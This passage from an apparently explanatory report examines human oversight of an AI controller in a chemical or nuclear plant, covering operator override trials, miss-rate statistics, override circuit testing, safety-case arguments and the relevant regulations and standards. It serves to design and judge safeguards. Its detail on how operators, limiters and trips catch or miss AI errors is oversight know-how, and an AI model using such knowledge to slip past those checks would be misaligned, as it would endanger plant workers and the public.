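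Ranking crews by correct overrides alone can be misleading. For example, two crews might each receive 40 wrong recommendations to keep the feed on and 60 right ones. Crew A rejects 34 of the wrong ones and 6 of the right ones. Crew B rejects 38 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. The next table applies the earlier illustrative costs of $500 million for a missed hazard and $1 million for a needless shutdown.

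| Chance that the hazard is real | Expected cost per decision, crew A | Expected cost per decision, crew B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $250,000 | $549,000 |
| 1% | $849,000 | $745,000 |

Crew B's suspicion does more good than harm only when the chance of a real hazard is above about 0.8 per cent. Managers should report both counts to the crew as information about the AI and the display. If managers judge individuals by their number of overrides, operators will adjust that number to look better.

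These trials also measure dependence directly. The AI has already failed in every trial with wrong advice, so the share of errors that operators miss is a direct estimate of the probability that the THERP formulas approximate. If operators miss 12 of 40 errors, the estimate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 17 to 47. In the illustrative case, a 30 per cent miss rate would leave about 0.15 uncaught errors a year before the protection system acts. With that result, even 40 trials are enough to rule out a miss rate of only 1 per cent for these operators.

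### How many trials a claim needs

Supporting a low miss rate takes far more trials than refuting one. If operators miss a fraction p of AI errors, the chance that they catch all of n independent errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a miss rate of no more than 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the owner needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 299. A single miss raises the requirement to 473 trials.

At 95 per cent confidence, 29 trials without a miss are enough to show that operators miss fewer than 10 per cent of the failures they should override, while showing a rate below 1 per cent takes 299. A plant with 20 operators who each do two surprise sessions a year could complete 29 trials in about nine months, but 299 would take seven and a half years. By then the owner would probably have retrained the AI several times and replaced some of the operators.

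The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which isn't true when 20 people do about 15 trials each. Someone who catches the first error is more likely to catch the next, and colleagues talk about the exercises. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. If r is 0.1, 299 trials are equivalent to about 125 independent ones, and a perfect record supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 2.4 per cent.

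Cheap desktop trials would provide larger samples, but they may be too easy. Yang and Park used students' results because professional operators rarely made errors on the same simplified simulator. The trials also support claims only about errors like those in the exercises. If the exercises cover ten kinds of AI error, 299 successes provide little evidence about how operators would handle an eleventh.

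At most plants, testing could support a claim that operators catch nine in ten AI errors, but not much more. That rate happens to match the usual British allowance for an operator's response to an alarm. If the design needs operators to catch 99 in 100, the owner should reduce the hazard or add equipment instead of running more exercises.

### One operator, several units

Remote control rooms and AI controllers encourage owners to give one operator more units to look after. Average workload is a poor guide to how many units one person can safely supervise. Suppose an operator supervises five tanks, and each needs ten minutes of attention twice in an eight-hour shift. The operator is busy for only about a fifth of the shift, but when one tank has a problem, there is about a one-in-six chance that the operator is already dealing with another. That chance is far higher than the 1 per cent miss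 rate in the original calculation.

Shared equipment further limits how many tanks an operator can save. If all five tanks use the same cooling pump, its failure starts five runaways at once. After detecting the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do, the operator has three minutes left. Shutting the feed and opening the emergency water takes two minutes per tank, so the operator can save only one. With a single button for each tank, the operator could act on all five in time, though the automatic trips should act sooner.

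A remote operator has less independent evidence than one on site. If the nearest fitter is 40 minutes from the site, sending someone to look at the pump is useless in the runaway and uses almost all of the 45-minute margin in the drift. If the communications link fails, the operator can't monitor or control the plant, so the equipment on site has to be able to cut the feed without instructions.

The owner should set the maximum number of units per operator using trials in which several units need help at once, including one with the link disconnected. When applying this limit, the owner should count only operators who are up to date with their manual practice. If too few of them are on shift, taking the AI out of service could add to their work, so the plant may also need to reduce output or stop some units.

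### Testing the override itself

The button also has to work. If the override circuit and its valves have a 2 per cent chance a year of failing unnoticed and are fully tested once a year, the average probability that the override won't work when needed is 1 per cent, by the same aT/2 formula as for a single sensor. Monthly testing would reduce it to less than 0.1 per cent.

This applies only if the test covers everything from the button to the valve. Suppose a monthly check of the button and wiring finds 60 per cent of the faults, and the rest, such as a jammed valve, are found only at an overhaul every four years. The average failure probability is then about 1.7 per cent, which is higher than with one full test a year.

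In a full test, technicians should press the button and time the feed valve as it closes, measure the flow of emergency water, and compare the relay's position with the mode display. They should then switch off the AI's computers, their power supply and the ordinary control network, and repeat the test from the panel. Repeating the test this way could reveal a shared power supply, like the one at Forsmark, before an accident.

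The best time to test the valve is at the start of a planned shutdown, when the tank has to stop anyway. Technicians should test the valve before they clean or exercise it, because either may free a jammed valve, which would then pass the test. An operator should press the button, so that the test also gives them practice.

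## Making and judging the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a plant is safe enough for a particular use. For the stirred tank, it would bring together the trip settings, the AI controller's limits, the override trials and the reasons for thinking they are enough. An assessor who did not work on the design then looks for ways the argument could be wrong.

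In British nuclear practice, the safety case for a computer system needs two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means that the developers followed good practice at every stage, and "independent confidence building" means that other people tested and analysed the finished system. Adelard finds both difficult for AI, because good practice for developing it is still unsettled and outsiders can do little with a trained model except test it. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) add that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. The safety case therefore has to rely mainly on the other parts of the plant.

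### What an owner can claim

Adelard describes three claims that an owner can make about an AI's failures, and one plant may need all of them for different hazards.

The simplest safety claim is that the plant can tolerate anything the AI does. The owner has to identify the full range of outputs, show that every combination is safe, and use conventional equipment to keep the outputs within that range. This claim usually fails because of an indirect effect that nobody listed. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI that analyses a nuclear plant's turbine maintenance records and recommends doing less maintenance. The AI controls nothing, but less maintenance may make the turbine trip more often, which may trip the reactor too. If reactor trips rise from one a year to three, the protection system has three times as many chances to fail.

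If some AI failures are dangerous, the owner can claim that other equipment or people will prevent the harm. The owner then needs evidence that each safeguard detects the failure without relying on the AI, acts within the time budget and brings the plant to a safe state, as well as evidence of how often the safeguard itself fails. The main weakness is usually that the safeguard depends on the AI, especially when the safeguard is a person. The three regulators point out that people can check an AI's advice on design or maintenance before anyone uses it, but may not have time to check an AI that controls the plant.

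The remaining claim is that the AI removes more risk than it adds. In the regulators' example, a robot handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box. The small risk that the robot damages the box may be worth taking if workers receive less radiation. The owner needs estimates of the risk with and without the AI, and the total must be tolerable in either case. Owners often make the mistake of comparing the AI with doing nothing, when a conventional improvement might bring most of the benefit. Adelard thinks an AI that is only marginally better on some inputs is unlikely to pass this test if it brings significant new hazards.

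### A draft case for the stirred tank

Suppose the owner wants the AI to adjust the tank's temperature and feed setpoints without asking first. A limiter, which is a simple program outside the AI, holds the temperature setpoint between 76 and 82 °C and the feed within 20 per cent of normal. The owner drafts this case:

| Hazard | Claim | Argument | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreacted feed builds up in a cold tank | The plant tolerates the AI's failure | Every permitted combination keeps the unreacted share below 7 per cent | Calculations and laboratory samples |
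| Tank overheats | Other safeguards prevent harm | The limiter, the operator and the trip can each stop a bad setpoint | Equipment tests; the usual allowance for operators |
| Composition drifts unnoticed | The AI removes more risk than it adds | The AI checks the heat balance every minute, not once a shift | Past plant records replayed through the AI |

For overheating, the owner uses illustrative figures. The AI makes a hazardous error 0.5 times a year, the limiter and the operator each miss one in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The accident rate is

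0.5 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.00005 a year,

or once in 20,000 years. The owner's target is once in 10,000 years, so the case appears to pass with a factor of two to spare.

For the drift, suppose a plant without the AI would have 200 accidents in a million years. The AI prevents 150 of these and, at the rate just calculated, causes 50 by overheating, so the plant has 100 fewer accidents overall.

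### Attacking the draft

The assessor changes one assumption at a time.

| Assessor's finding | Effect on the calculation | Overheating accident |
|---|---|---|
| One AI error in 20 comes from a faulty probe that every safeguard also uses | These errors pass all three safeguards | Once in 40 years |
| For five weeks a year, the cooling water is colder than in any test | If errors are 20 times as common then, the AI makes about 1.4 a year | Once in 7,000 years |
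| In trials, operators missed 12 of 40 AI errors | The operator misses three in ten | Once in 6,700 years |
| The supplier retrains the AI every six months | Six months without an error supports only a rate below 6 a year | Once in 1,700 years |

The shared probe adds by far the most risk. If it reads low, none of the three safeguards detects that the tank is too hot. Giving the trip its own probe improves the result to about once in 3,400 years, still short of the target. If the operator can also see the second probe's reading and uses it to catch nine in ten of these errors, the rate falls to about once in 14,000 years.

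The assessor has no data on how the AI behaves with very cold water, so the factor of 20 is a guess. But the owner has no data either, and the owner has to make the safety case. The owner can either test the AI in those conditions or have a monitor suspend it whenever the water is too cold, giving up its benefits for five weeks a year.

The one-in-ten allowance for the operator came from general guidance, whereas the trials measured this crew with this AI. The owner could improve the display and repeat the trials. Or it could claim nothing for the operator and upgrade the trip until it fails one time in 500, which gives exactly once in 10,000 years. The operator would keep the override button, but the safety case would no longer depend on it.

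The problem of frequent retraining is harder to fix, because it takes about six years of error-free operation to show that the AI makes fewer than 0.5 errors a year. It is better to make the safety case depend less on the AI's error rate. If the limiter missed only one bad setpoint in a hundred, the tank would meet the target even with six AI errors a year. The limiter would then have to meet the same kind of standard as a protection system.

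The drift argument is also seriously flawed because a short conventional program could calculate the same heat balance. If that program prevented 140 of the 200 accidents and caused none, it would beat the AI's net gain of 100, and the owner would have no safety reason to let the AI move the setpoints.

*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a similar exercise for a nuclear plant. An international group of regulators, plant owners and technologists wrote a mock safety case for an AI that detects anomalies in live plant data, then examined it over two workshops. When they considered using the AI to justify running closer to the plant's limits, they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and concluded that explainability alone was not enough for uses with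 serious safety consequences. The exercise was done only on paper, so it can't show how such a plant would perform.

### Which rules are binding

Existing safety law applies to plants that use AI. Under Britain's COMAH regulations, for example, the owner of a large chemical site must write a safety report, review it at least every five years and revise it where necessary before a significant change. British nuclear site licences require arrangements for producing safety cases and controlling modifications.

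Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

Whether this covers a plant depends on what its AI does. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so AI in a power station can qualify. Chemical works are not on the list, but their AI can still qualify if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. An AI that only adjusts setpoints for efficiency may fall outside both groups, although an owner would find this hard to argue if its failure could endanger people.

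These duties have not yet started. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Standards for protection systems

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. Neither is law, but British and American regulators treat both as good practice. Both grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails on between one in ten and one in a hundred demands, and each level up to SIL 4 is ten times stricter. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 or above. That advice does not cover an AI that adjusts setpoints outside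 the protection system.

IEC 61511 limits what the owner can claim for such an AI if it is part of the ordinary controls. Under the 2016 edition, the owner can't assume that ordinary controls fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If those controls start the hazard, the owner can count only one other safeguard within them, and only for a tenfold reduction in risk. The draft case breaks this rule if the limiter and the operator's alarm both run in the DCS. Counting only one of them raises the estimated accident rate to once in 2,000 years.

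Under the standard, the ordinary controls and the protection system should also not share a probe or other device whose failure could both start the hazard and disable the trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

Standards for AI in safety functions are less mature. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The tank falls in the second group. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements.

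Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to go further, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. An owner can borrow ideas from these drafts but should not present compliance with one as settled good practice.

### Guidance and the missing number

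CNSC, ONR and NRC state that their 2024 paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that approval by one of them would not commit the others. But they suggest that the owner start by listing the existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, then identify the parts that don't work for AI and find a safeguard for each gap.

The NRC also had the Southwest Research Institute review its guidance for such gaps. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides. Many of the guides assume that people carry out tests and inspections by hand, but the regulations themselves mostly require that an action be completed, without specifying that a human must do it. The review does not change any rules. It also leaves open whether operators should train only on the controls that people still operate, which would be a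 mistake in a plant that relies on human override.

In voluntary principles published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They add that current AI standards are written mainly for office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety certification plants require.

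None of these sources of law or guidance sets a success rate for human oversight.

| Source | What it asks for | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop the AI | None |
| CNSC, ONR and NRC | Consideration of how people monitor the AI, take over and hand back | None |
| CISA | A human in the loop, especially for critical actions | None |

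The gap is clearest in the AI Act, where Article 15 requires the supplier to declare how accurate the AI is, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often the overseer catches its mistakes. An owner could document the stop button, the display and the training without knowing whether operators catch nine errors in ten or one. Without results from override trials, the safety case should not count the operator as a safeguard.

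### When to reopen the case

Approval applies to a particular AI, plant and crew, so the safety case should list in advance the changes that would end that approval, with a measurable trigger for each.

| Change | Trigger | What the owner must check again | Mode in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any retraining or supplier update | AI's error rate and benefits; override trials | Previous approved version, or conventional automatic |
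| Drift in plant data | Heat-balance error stays at twice its usual size for a week | Sensors, the AI's limits and its accuracy on recent data | AI suspended |
| Changed crew | A quarter of the operators are new, or fewer work each shift | Training and override trials | Conventional automatic |
| Rising rate of overrides | Six in a month when two is usual | The reason for each override | AI suspended |

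Adelard warns that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter a model, so engineers can't safely retest only the part they meant to improve. The calculations for the limiter and the trip remain valid if they never depended on the model. The new version can run in the background, with its recommendations hidden from the operators, while engineers compare them with what the plant needed. CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that disclose AI features and let the operator disable them. The contract should also forbid updates without the owner's consent, so that a supplier can't replace the approved model on its own.

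A change to the plant can invalidate the safety case even if the AI stays the same. Suppose a new supplier's reactant releases 15 per cent more heat. With the old reactant, a loss of cooling at the lowest temperature and highest feed the AI is permitted to set could have taken the tank to about 142 °C. With the new one, the tank could pass the vessel's limit of 150 °C, so the claim that every permitted setpoint is safe no longer holds. CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish between data drift, in which the data the AI receives changes, and model drift, in which the model no longer describes the process accurately. The new reactant could cause model drift without producing unusual readings, so purchasing staff need to know that a change of supplier can mean the safety case has to be reviewed.

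The evidence that operators will override AI errors weakens when the crew changes. Suppose 20 operators completed 29 trials between them without missing an AI error, which is enough to claim a miss rate below 10 per cent. If eight of them leave, only about 17 of those trials were done by operators still on the crew, which is enough to claim only that the miss rate is below about 16 per cent.

The number of overrides varies by chance, and the trigger for an investigation should allow for this. If operators normally override the AI twice a month, six or more in a month would happen by chance about once in five years. That is rare enough to justify an investigation, which may find a worn sensor, a deteriorating model or a new operator who is more careful than the others. A fall in overrides deserves attention too. At the same usual rate, three months without any would happen by chance only one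 time in 400. The AI may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking it, and a few unannounced simulator sessions would help show which.
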